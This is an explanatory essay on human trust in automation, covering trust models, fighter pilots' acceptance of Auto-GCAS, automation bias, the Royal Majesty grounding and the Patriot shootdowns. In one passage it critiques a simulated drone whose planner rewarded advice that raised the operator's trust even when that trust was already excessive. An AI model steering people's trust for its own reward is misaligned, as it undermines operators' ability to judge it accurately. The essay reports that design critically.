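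The formula suggests a different reading of Yang and colleagues' results. People can lose trust faster than they gain it even if they give successes and failures the same weight. Suppose the pilot with *α* = 12 and *β* = 2 gave each a weight of 1. One more success would raise trust by about 0.01, and one more failure would lower it by about 0.06. The failure would have six times the effect because the pilot expected success and so would learn little from it.

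### What the fitted weights look like

Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. Failures generally had a larger weight than successes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports average weights for 130 people who did a similar task with a detector that was right only 62–70% of the time. A success had a weight of 1.64 and a failure 2.57, so a failure counted about 1.6 times as much, compared with three times in the example. The average starting totals were 176.57 for *α* and 154.68 for *β*.

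Someone with exactly these values would start at a trust of 0.53. A first failure would lower it by only 0.004, and about two successes would restore it. The change is small because the starting totals are so large. Those totals may overstate how settled people's trust was, because the model also uses them to describe how much a person's ratings vary, so steady ratings raise them.

The averages also hide differences between people. Chung and Yang sorted participants into the three groups that Guo and Yang had found earlier. Trust followed the model fairly closely in the largest group, 91 people whom Chung and Yang call Bayesian decision makers. Another 25 were disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low, and 14 were oscillators, whose trust swung widely.

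For the 91 Bayesian decision makers, a success had a higher average weight (2.21) than a failure (1.88). But someone with the group's average values would start at a trust of 0.64, which means they would expect success more than failure. Because of that expectation, a first failure would still move their trust about one and a half times as far as a first success.

The disbelievers checked the pictures themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they scored lower overall because each check took time from a second task, keeping a drifting circle on target. The scoring in this task therefore did not reward distrusting the detector, even though it was wrong a third of the time.

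Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's group from a questionnaire. Disbelievers, for example, expected less of automation, and oscillators were more extroverted. The predictions were right for 70% of the people they were tested on. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" every time would have done about as well, because 91 of the 130 participants (also 70%) were in that group. But the method had some success at identifying people in the two smaller groups, whom that guess would always miss.

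### How far to believe the model

In Guo and Yang's test, the Beta model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison was a little unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the machine's record of successes and failures. OPTIMo normally also uses operators' actions, such as taking control. The Beta model also learned from participants' first ten trust ratings and then from every tenth one. Its error grew to 0.085 when it got a rating only every 25 trials.

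Where a machine's reliability never changes, the model predicts that trust will settle at a fixed level. If *r* is the reliability, that level is

*rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*f)

With the illustrative weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, trust in a 90% reliable drone would settle at 0.75. More flights would not correct this, because the pilot would keep weighting each failure three times as heavily as each success. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.90. So in this model, experience leads to calibrated trust only if the operator weights successes and failures equally. Even then, a trust rating of 0.90 would have to mean the same as 90% reliability, which nobody has established.

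In Lee and Moray's model the effect of an old fault fades, but in the Beta model it stays in *β* permanently and later successes only dilute it. This works badly if the machine changes. For example, a pilot who has seen 200 successes and 10 failures has an *α* of 202, a *β* of 32 and a trust of 0.86. If the drone's radar then breaks and the drone fails ten times in a row, the model predicts a trust of 0.77, which is hard to believe of a pilot whose life is at risk. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed constant ability, and that their participants had all 100 trials within a short period. The next section covers better evidence on trust that pilots built up over years, from Auto-GCAS, a system that takes the controls of a fighter to stop it hitting the ground.

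### Does distrust spread from one drone to the next?

When one of four drones makes a mistake, the pilot may still judge each drone on its own record, which is component-specific trust, or may trust all four less, which is system-wide trust. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe a 2009 study by Keller and Rice that found the second pattern, in which errors by unreliable components reduced people's trust in reliable ones. Researchers call this contagion or the pull-down effect.

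Most of this research had used undergraduates, so Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested it on 13 experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. Mator and Piper's slides describe the task. Each pilot flew six missions with four simulated CCAs. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind in the formation before correcting itself, and the pilot had 20 seconds to report the lag. If the pilot missed it, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each mission, the pilot rated the drones and picked one to strike a valuable ground target. Each pilot thus made 24 drone observations, four of which (17%) included an error.

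Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone made an error. The pilots found the unreliable drone more demanding to work with than the reliable ones. The researchers also used two types of drone, named SNAKE and LION, in some missions to see whether this would help pilots judge the drones separately. It made no detectable difference, perhaps because the missions gave pilots little reason to care which type was which, as Lyons suggested.

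Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out contagion. In a simple paired comparison with 13 people, an average difference has to reach about 0.6 of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of spread. The error was also mild, since the pilot could see which drone had lagged and it caught up without help. A drone that fired at the wrong target might well damage trust in the others. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication.

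Distrust of one drone should sometimes spread to the others. If a drone lags because of a fault in software that all four share, the pilot should expect the others to lag too, but if it lags because a bird has damaged its engine, the pilot has learned nothing about the other three. Pilots need to know the cause to calibrate their trust, and those in this experiment had little information about it.

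### Winning trust back

The simplest way for a machine to regain trust is to work properly again. Jieun Lee found that people who lost trust in a system after a fault regained it as they used the system without further errors. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes an automated driving experiment in which participants rated their trust at each road junction. Their trust typically fell sharply when they discovered that the automation was imperfect, then recovered gradually over the following junctions if no more errors occurred.

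Designers can also have the machine respond to a failure with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. Kalluri reviews experiments on these four strategies, which are borrowed from research on human relationships, and the results are mixed. Apologies worked better on people who thought a robot could have emotions, and explanations on people who thought it could have intentions. In a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert, none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness after it had failed them three times. Timing may also matter. In a 2024 study by Tower and Brooks, a robot that acknowledged a failure unprompted kept 41% more trust than one that explained itself only afterwards.

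An apology doesn't change how likely the machine is to fail, so a pilot who trusts the machine again because of one may be worse off. An explanation can be more useful if it lets the pilot predict when the failure will happen again, such as whenever the sea is rough.

Kalluri also ran a computer simulation of human-robot teams, in which simulated people gained and lost trust according to programmed rules. Average trust was highest (73.2) in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. It was lowest (38.2) in a recovery scenario that had the highest productivity.

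In Kalluri's simulation, a robot that failed two-thirds of its tasks remained popular, which Kalluri takes as a sign that trust doesn't always follow performance. That is true, but the simulation is weak evidence of how often it happens in real life. Yang and colleagues' human participants trusted the more reliable aids more. The simulation also reproduced the strength of the effects found in human experiments for only four of the eight factors that Kalluri checked. The robot's popularity probably reflects the programmed rules more than human behavior.

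### Machines that estimate the operator's trust

Researchers want to predict trust partly so that a machine can adapt to it. In combat, a drone would have to estimate the pilot's trust from very few ratings. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for this. Like Lee and Moray's model, it predicts trust from the previous level of trust and the machine's current performance. But it uses one set of parameters when performance is above a threshold and another when it is below, so it can describe a person whose trust falls quickly and rises slowly.

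The model also updates only when something has changed by more than a set amount, which avoids constant questions. To fit it, Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors chose how widely to spread the robots. A wider formation moved faster but was worse at confirming that it had found someone. The researchers then looked for groups of people whose trust changed in similar ways. If such groups exist, a machine could assign a new operator to one instead of learning everything about that person from scratch.

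In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had a simulated drone estimate each participant's trust with the Beta model and take that estimate into account when choosing its advice. The 45 participants each searched 100 houses for threats. At each house, the drone recommended either going straight in, which was quick but risky, or sending an armoured robot first, which took about ten seconds. The model's typical prediction error was 0.127, nearly twice what Guo and Yang had reported for their simpler task.

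The drone planned as if a person with a trust of 0.7 would follow its advice 70% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Trust predicts behaviour much less precisely than that, as the Army aviators showed. The drone's calculations also rewarded advice that increased trust, most heavily early in the mission. This reward favours advice that raises trust even when the operator already trusts the drone too much.

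## Why did fighter pilots accept a system that takes the controls?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. According to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), the US Air Force brought it into service on F-16s in September 2014, after three decades of development.

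Fighter pilots like to be in control and can switch the system off, but they have a good reason to want it. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that these accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

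### From detection to the return of control

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map and compares that profile with the aircraft's projected path. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control as soon as the aircraft is out of danger. The manoeuvre requires no action from the pilot, who can override it.

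In January 2020, an F-16 pilot passed out at 15,800 feet over Nevada. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. The pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center said the pilot's actions alone would have come too late.

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority:

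1. Do no harm: the system must not hurt the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: it must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision: it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

It may seem odd to put the purpose of the system last, but the order makes sense when pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent every crash, but it interferes so often that pilots turn it off on half their flights. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it will prevent only half of them. A version that prevents 98% of crashes and never annoys anyone will do almost twice as well. (The designers' actual aim was to prevent up to 98% of the accidents of this kind in the historical record.)

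### A budget of 1.5 seconds

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who then had to pull up. They gave so many false alarms that pilots turned them off, and they could not help an unconscious pilot. Niedober and colleagues report that a Defense Department analysis in 2005–06 found that these accidents were as frequent as before, despite the many warning systems added.

To find out what pilots would tolerate, engineers ran flight tests in the 1990s in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The limit was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. Pilots would consider an automatic pull-up any earlier than that a nuisance, so these 1.5 seconds are called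 the nuisance budget.

Previous researchers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because aircraft descend at very different speeds. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) describes two incidents. One F-22 was losing 9,400 feet a minute, or about 235 feet in 1.5 seconds. Another was flying at about 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down, so it was losing nearly 1,200 feet in the same time. A fixed height that suited the first would be far too low for the second.

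The system can't wait until the very last moment, because there are errors in its map, its sensors and its model of the pull-up. It has to start early enough to allow for them, and Niedober and colleagues explain that the engineers had 1.5 seconds to spend on this allowance. If the errors require one second, the system will act later than an alert pilot would and still clear the ground. If they require two, it will annoy pilots, and the engineers will need a better map or model. (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, describe the system more simply, as pulling up when 1.5 seconds remain.)

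The budget also explains why no warning system could have satisfied the pilots. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react reliably, so a warning would have to sound half a second before the pilots' comfort limit. Auto-GCAS eliminates the reaction time by taking the controls. Pilots seemed most likely to resent this feature, but it allowed the system to avoid false alarms.

Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 100,000 times and pass out in ten of those dives. Suppose also that in 1% of the other dives, the pilot pulls up in the half-second between the warning and the comfort limit. The warning will sound about 1,000 times for pilots who are in no trouble and ten times for pilots who have passed out. Auto-GCAS will do nothing in those 1,000 dives, because the pilots will have pulled up before it needs to act.

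### What the test pilots said

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found four main influences on their trust in the system. The most important was that it avoided false alarms. The second was its reliability, which the pilots had seen for themselves. One series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The third was a display that helped pilots anticipate when the system would act, and the fourth was that it used a manoeuvre they already knew from training. The pilots therefore trusted the system because of how it worked as well as its record, and Lee and See would expect such trust to be more stable than trust based on the record alone.

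Koltai and colleagues, who report on the same group, found that the pilots' trust also depended on other people. Some trusted the system more before flying with it because they thought highly of the teams that built it. Pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. But there was gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Some pilots who believed they had flown with it had flown with a different system.

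Eleven of the pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph of trust against capability. They tended to start well below the line where trust matches capability and end slightly below it, which Koltai and colleagues attribute partly to healthy scepticism. Because the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves, and had to rate their initial trust from memory, the graph shows only that they thought their trust was about right.

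Niedober and colleagues asked engineers on the project to predict where the pilots would put themselves on the graph. One engineer marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. The distinction is useful because a pilot could trust the system to save the aircraft and still switch it off over doubts that it would stay out of the way of the mission.

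Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour, and that interviews cannot establish what causes trust. The pilots may be right that the familiar manoeuvre made them trust the system more, but nobody tested a version with an unfamiliar one.

### Pilots who had never seen it act

Researchers next surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online. Only 17 of them, about 12%, had experienced an activation, so the others' trust had to come from other sources, such as training, reputation and colleagues' experiences. The survey linked pilots' trust to human factors, to what they had learned about the system and to their situation, much like the three layers Hoff and Bashir had proposed. Because the survey measured attitudes, it can't show which of these produced the trust.

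The Air Force also planned a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust developed. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the first year, F-16 pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. News of lives saved was one influence on their trust. The pilots also said that activations did not harm reputations, which the researchers had not expected. Koltai and colleagues had found that parts of the Air Force believed good pilots don't fly into the ground, and a pilot who fears looking incompetent has a reason to switch the system off.

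Pilots' tendency to blame the system's faults on hardware also influenced their trust. If a sensor is broken, a pilot can reasonably get it fixed and keep trusting the design. But if the fault is in the software, a pilot who blames the hardware will trust the system too much, and so will everyone else who hears that explanation.

The finding that pilots trusted the system "appropriately" comes from interviews, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of their expectations with the system's performance. That comparison would be difficult because the system acts so rarely. Unlike the participants in the previous section's experiments, a pilot who has never had an activation can't learn from personal experience of the system's successes and failures.

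### Could the chevrons encourage pilots to fly lower?

Two chevrons, or arrowheads, helped test pilots anticipate the system. They appear at the left and right of the head-up display (the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information) when the system detects a possible collision. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the automatic pull-up begins.

The chevrons give the pilot a chance to pull up first and make the system's action less surprising. But they also show how much room is left, and Lyons et al. and Koltai et al. both worried that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it.

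The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested systems during development typically wanted them off, while those who tested systems for operational use typically wanted them on. The first-year field interviews also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations, but did not establish that they do. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to test this by comparing how low two groups of pilots flew, one with the chevrons and one without.

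Some extra risk-taking would not cancel out the benefit. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, the number of crashes would return to its old level only if pilots got into 50 times as many otherwise fatal dives. But the 98% figure is based on accidents among pilots flying without the system. It may be too high for pilots who fly lower because they have it, since flying lower leaves less room for an error in the map or the sensors.

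### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Aviationist had already reported 12 F-16s in April 2022, so either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or Lockheed Martin's figure is out of date.

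The Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the system sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up before the system took over. Whether this was a save depends on what the pilot would have done without the warning, which nobody can know for certain.

Even a definite activation does not always mean that the system saved the pilot. About 17 of the surveyed pilots had experienced a definite activation, which is more than the total number of F-16 pilots the system is known to have saved. In some of the activations not counted as saves, the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway.

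Other forces want the system too. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel is to put it on its F-16s. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation after one of its F-16s disappeared on a night mission in January 2026. These decisions show that air forces value the system, but they don't show how much their pilots trust it.

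### An unusually easy case

Auto-GCAS has a narrow task and acts so rarely that most pilots never have to give up control. When it does act, the benefit is obvious, because the pilot survives and the squadron knows why. A drone that watches the northern sector for an hour and reports nothing gives the pilot no such proof that it has done its job.

A pilot also risks less by trusting Auto-GCAS than by trusting a drone's report. A pilot who relies on a mistaken report may be worse off than one who had no drone and searched the sector in person. If Auto-GCAS fails to pull up, the pilot is usually no worse off than in an aircraft without it, unless the pilot was flying lower because they were relying on it.

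## Why do operators miss the errors of a machine that usually works?

Checking a reliable machine is dull and rarely uncovers an error. Suppose a drone's reports are right 99% of the time and each takes ten seconds to check. A pilot who checks them all will take about 17 minutes, on average, to find each error. If the drone improves to 99.9%, finding each error will take almost three hours. The pilot also has an aircraft to fly and three other drones to supervise, and attention to those tasks is useful more often.

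Skipping the checks also seems safe. A pilot who accepts 100 reports from the better drone without checking has a 90% chance of missing nothing, and may well conclude that checking would have been a waste of time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe this as a feedback loop in *Misuse of automation*. Good advice raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks less, and then checks even less if nothing bad happens. Failures lower trust and lead to more checking, but they are rare in a machine that usually works.

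### A steady machine gets less scrutiny

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves.

The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at 87.5% for half of them and 56.25% for the other half. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while those with changing reliability caught about 82%. Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from whether it varied. One explanation is that changing reliability gives people a reason to keep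 checking the machine.

The gap in failure detection between steady and unsteady automation took about 20 minutes to appear, and it depended on what else people had to do. Those who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures with either kind of automation. So people could spot the failures, but they stopped checking the gauges often enough when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

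### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. They studied complacency in people who monitor an automatic process, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, and automation bias in people who use decision aids. Automation bias means relying on the machine's advice instead of properly examining the evidence, and it can cause errors of both omission and commission.

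Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator who stops watching an autopilot and one who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the gauges have both moved their attention elsewhere. The machine, the situation and the person all affect how much attention shifts.

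The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, for example, pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, they tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

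Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The next section covers whether practice with a failing machine is more effective.

### Looking without seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that operators can look at the right display and still miss an error. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by making operators open that display before they accept any advice.

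Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, most of them got a diagnosis from an automated aid. They could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each click showed a reading for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each student had looked at.

After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students followed it. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who had looked at contradictory readings and still followed the aid had spent no longer than when the aid was right, which suggests they looked at the readings without paying much attention to them.

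The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what such people had noticed. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked the student what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues had already reported this experiment in 2010, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, for different reasons:

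- Six had not looked at all the evidence they needed.
- Four had looked at it all but could not correctly report what it showed. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.
- One had looked, remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, but could not clearly explain why.

Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. But the students were questioned after they had decided, so some of those who followed the aid may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention the more likely explanation. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2007 simulator study in which airline pilots looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

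Tracking an operator's eyes or clicks is an unreliable way to measure checking. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice would have counted as having checked it if judged only by their clicks.

### Does a longer run of success make it worse?

The second experiment also tested how much good experience it takes to make people careless. Half the students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other half received 20. Within each half, some students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many in each group of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis.

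| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 6 | 3 |
| Second failure | 0 | 2 |

The length of the run had no significant effect. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and five after the long one. This counts against the idea that people check less as successes accumulate, but it doesn't refute it, because the longest run took only two hours and a ship's crew may use the same navigation system for years.

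Having seen the aid fail before made more difference. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. These numbers are small, and a split of eight and three would not have been statistically significant. But students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the readings they needed over the two-hour session, 97.4% compared with 92.0% for the others.

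An early failure sharply reduced the students' trust, which then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly everything. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the effect of the failure would have seemed mostly gone.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving the wrong answer or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in another process-control simulation. Participants first got used to an aid that gave correct diagnoses. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

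The aid made people faster and more accurate while it worked. When it disappeared, they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell much further, presumably because they thought they already had the diagnosis and didn't realise they needed to work one out themselves, as they would have if the aid had given none.

But a missing answer is obvious only to someone who is expecting one, unlike the silence of a drone on watch.

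### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had worked loose. The satellite signal first dropped out at 12:52 and was permanently lost by 13:12.

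The GPS unit then switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating position from speed and compass heading. It did not correct for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates until the ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next day, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The error lasted about 33 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See gave.

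The officers had many chances to notice it.

| Time | What the officers could have noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 13:12, 9 June | "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS screen, meaning no valid satellite position and dead reckoning | Nobody noticed |
| About 18:45, 10 June | A radar target where they expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer assumed it was that buoy |
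| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, off the port side | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
| By about 21:45 | No sign of the next buoy | The second officer told the ship's master that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. Every hour they copied coordinates from the GPS screen onto the chart, but they all testified that they never saw the letters. Like Manzey's students, they seem to have looked at the display without taking in what it showed.

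A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the right position. The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

The officers believed that a GPS failure would be obvious. When the signal had dropped out before, an alarm had usually sounded and the map on the radar screen had jumped about. The alarm worked by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. This time the GPS was using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The hourly positions on the chart couldn't reveal the error either, because they also came from the GPS.

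Experience of failure can therefore mislead as well as protect. The officers had learned to expect a noisy failure, and this one was quiet.

The master sought independent evidence by telephoning to ask whether his officers had seen the buoys. But the chief officer had probably seen a different buoy, which marks a wreck about 17 miles west of the ship's intended route. Glare from the setting sun had kept him from confirming which buoy it was. The second officer had not seen a buoy, but the GPS showed the ship on track, so he said he had.

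The grounding began with an omission error, when the officers missed the GPS failure because no alarm sounded. The second officer's mistake that evening was closer to a commission error, because he relied on the position on the screen even though the lights and the missing buoy contradicted it. The autopilot manufacturer's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

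### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

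The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado had appeared on the battery's screen under the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

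This was a commission error because the crew acted on a wrong classification. Unlike the second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, they did check, but a missile and a friendly aircraft with broken equipment both fail to answer, so the crew could not tell them apart by checking. A wider picture of nearby friendly aircraft would have helped, but the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board also found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

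A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the system's software. That might make sense under a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to check the software's judgments, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, about four of 13 apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The operators needed to know this, and they could not have learned it from a record of how well the system recognised real missiles.

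### Is "complacency" an unfair word?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. An operator with several jobs has to divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. Suppose a drone's fault shows on the display for ten seconds, and the pilot's other duties allow a glance only once a minute. The pilot will catch about one fault in six, and missing the other five is not evidence of complacency.

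After an accident, an operator who skipped the check that would have revealed the fault looks negligent, because people overlook the thousands of other skipped checks that would have found nothing wrong.

The objection is right that a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency, but it doesn't show that complacency never happens. To prove complacency, researchers have to work out how often an operator should check, using the stakes and the chance of error described earlier, and compare that with how often the operator does check.

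The experiments partly do this. Manzey and colleagues knew which readings each diagnosis required and had told the students in the second experiment always to check, so they could say that students who had never seen a failure left out 8% of the necessary readings. Some students in the first experiment stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, which was sensible, and the researchers did not count this against them. Still, complete checking may not be the best policy for someone with two other tasks to do. The 1993 experiment has a similar gap. The people who caught 82% of the failures showed that people can do better than 33%, but a full comparison would also have to include any decline in their steering and fuel management.

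The calculation is easier for the *Royal Majesty*. If comparing the GPS with Loran-C takes $1 of an officer's time, doing it every hour of the 41-hour voyage would cost $41. Assuming the comparison always reveals an error of this kind, hourly checks would pay for themselves by preventing one $7 million grounding in about 170,000 voyages. The officers had little else to do in calm seas and clear weather, so they were checking too little.

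But they may have been checking about the right amount, given what they believed about the ship. If every GPS failure had set off an alarm, they would have had no reason to compare the two systems. Their mistake was partly about how the alarm worked, and nobody had formally trained them on the system. The NTSB's finding on the probable cause named the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, but also the company's failure to train its officers and faults in the system's design.

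The Patriot crew are a weaker example of complacency. They had only a minute, they used the check available to them, and they might have died if they had waited and the missile had been real. Watching the screen more closely would not have shown them that the Tornado was friendly.

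## Does meeting failures in a simulator make operators more careful?

A trainer can tell operators that a machine sometimes fails, or let them experience a failure in a simulator. Telling them is cheaper, but the autopilot manual on the *Royal Majesty* contained a warning, and the ship's officers still trusted an incorrect position for 33 hours.

In experiments that Manzey helped run, a few failures during training made people check more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which he later wrote with Parasuraman, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Both can be true, because training can reduce a problem without preventing it. The experiments give some idea of how much training helps and which problems it helps with.

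### Two missed alarms in a spacecraft

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice, using a version of the simulated life-support system from the previous section. The automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke. It also diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions for finding faults. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session, and learned to use the aid on another day. The researchers told everyone that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check the system.

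The students then practised on ten faults. For the warning group, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten, but for the practice group it gave no alarm for two. The experimenters asked these students to write down every fault they found and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so that anyone who overlooked a fault the aid had missed would learn of it.

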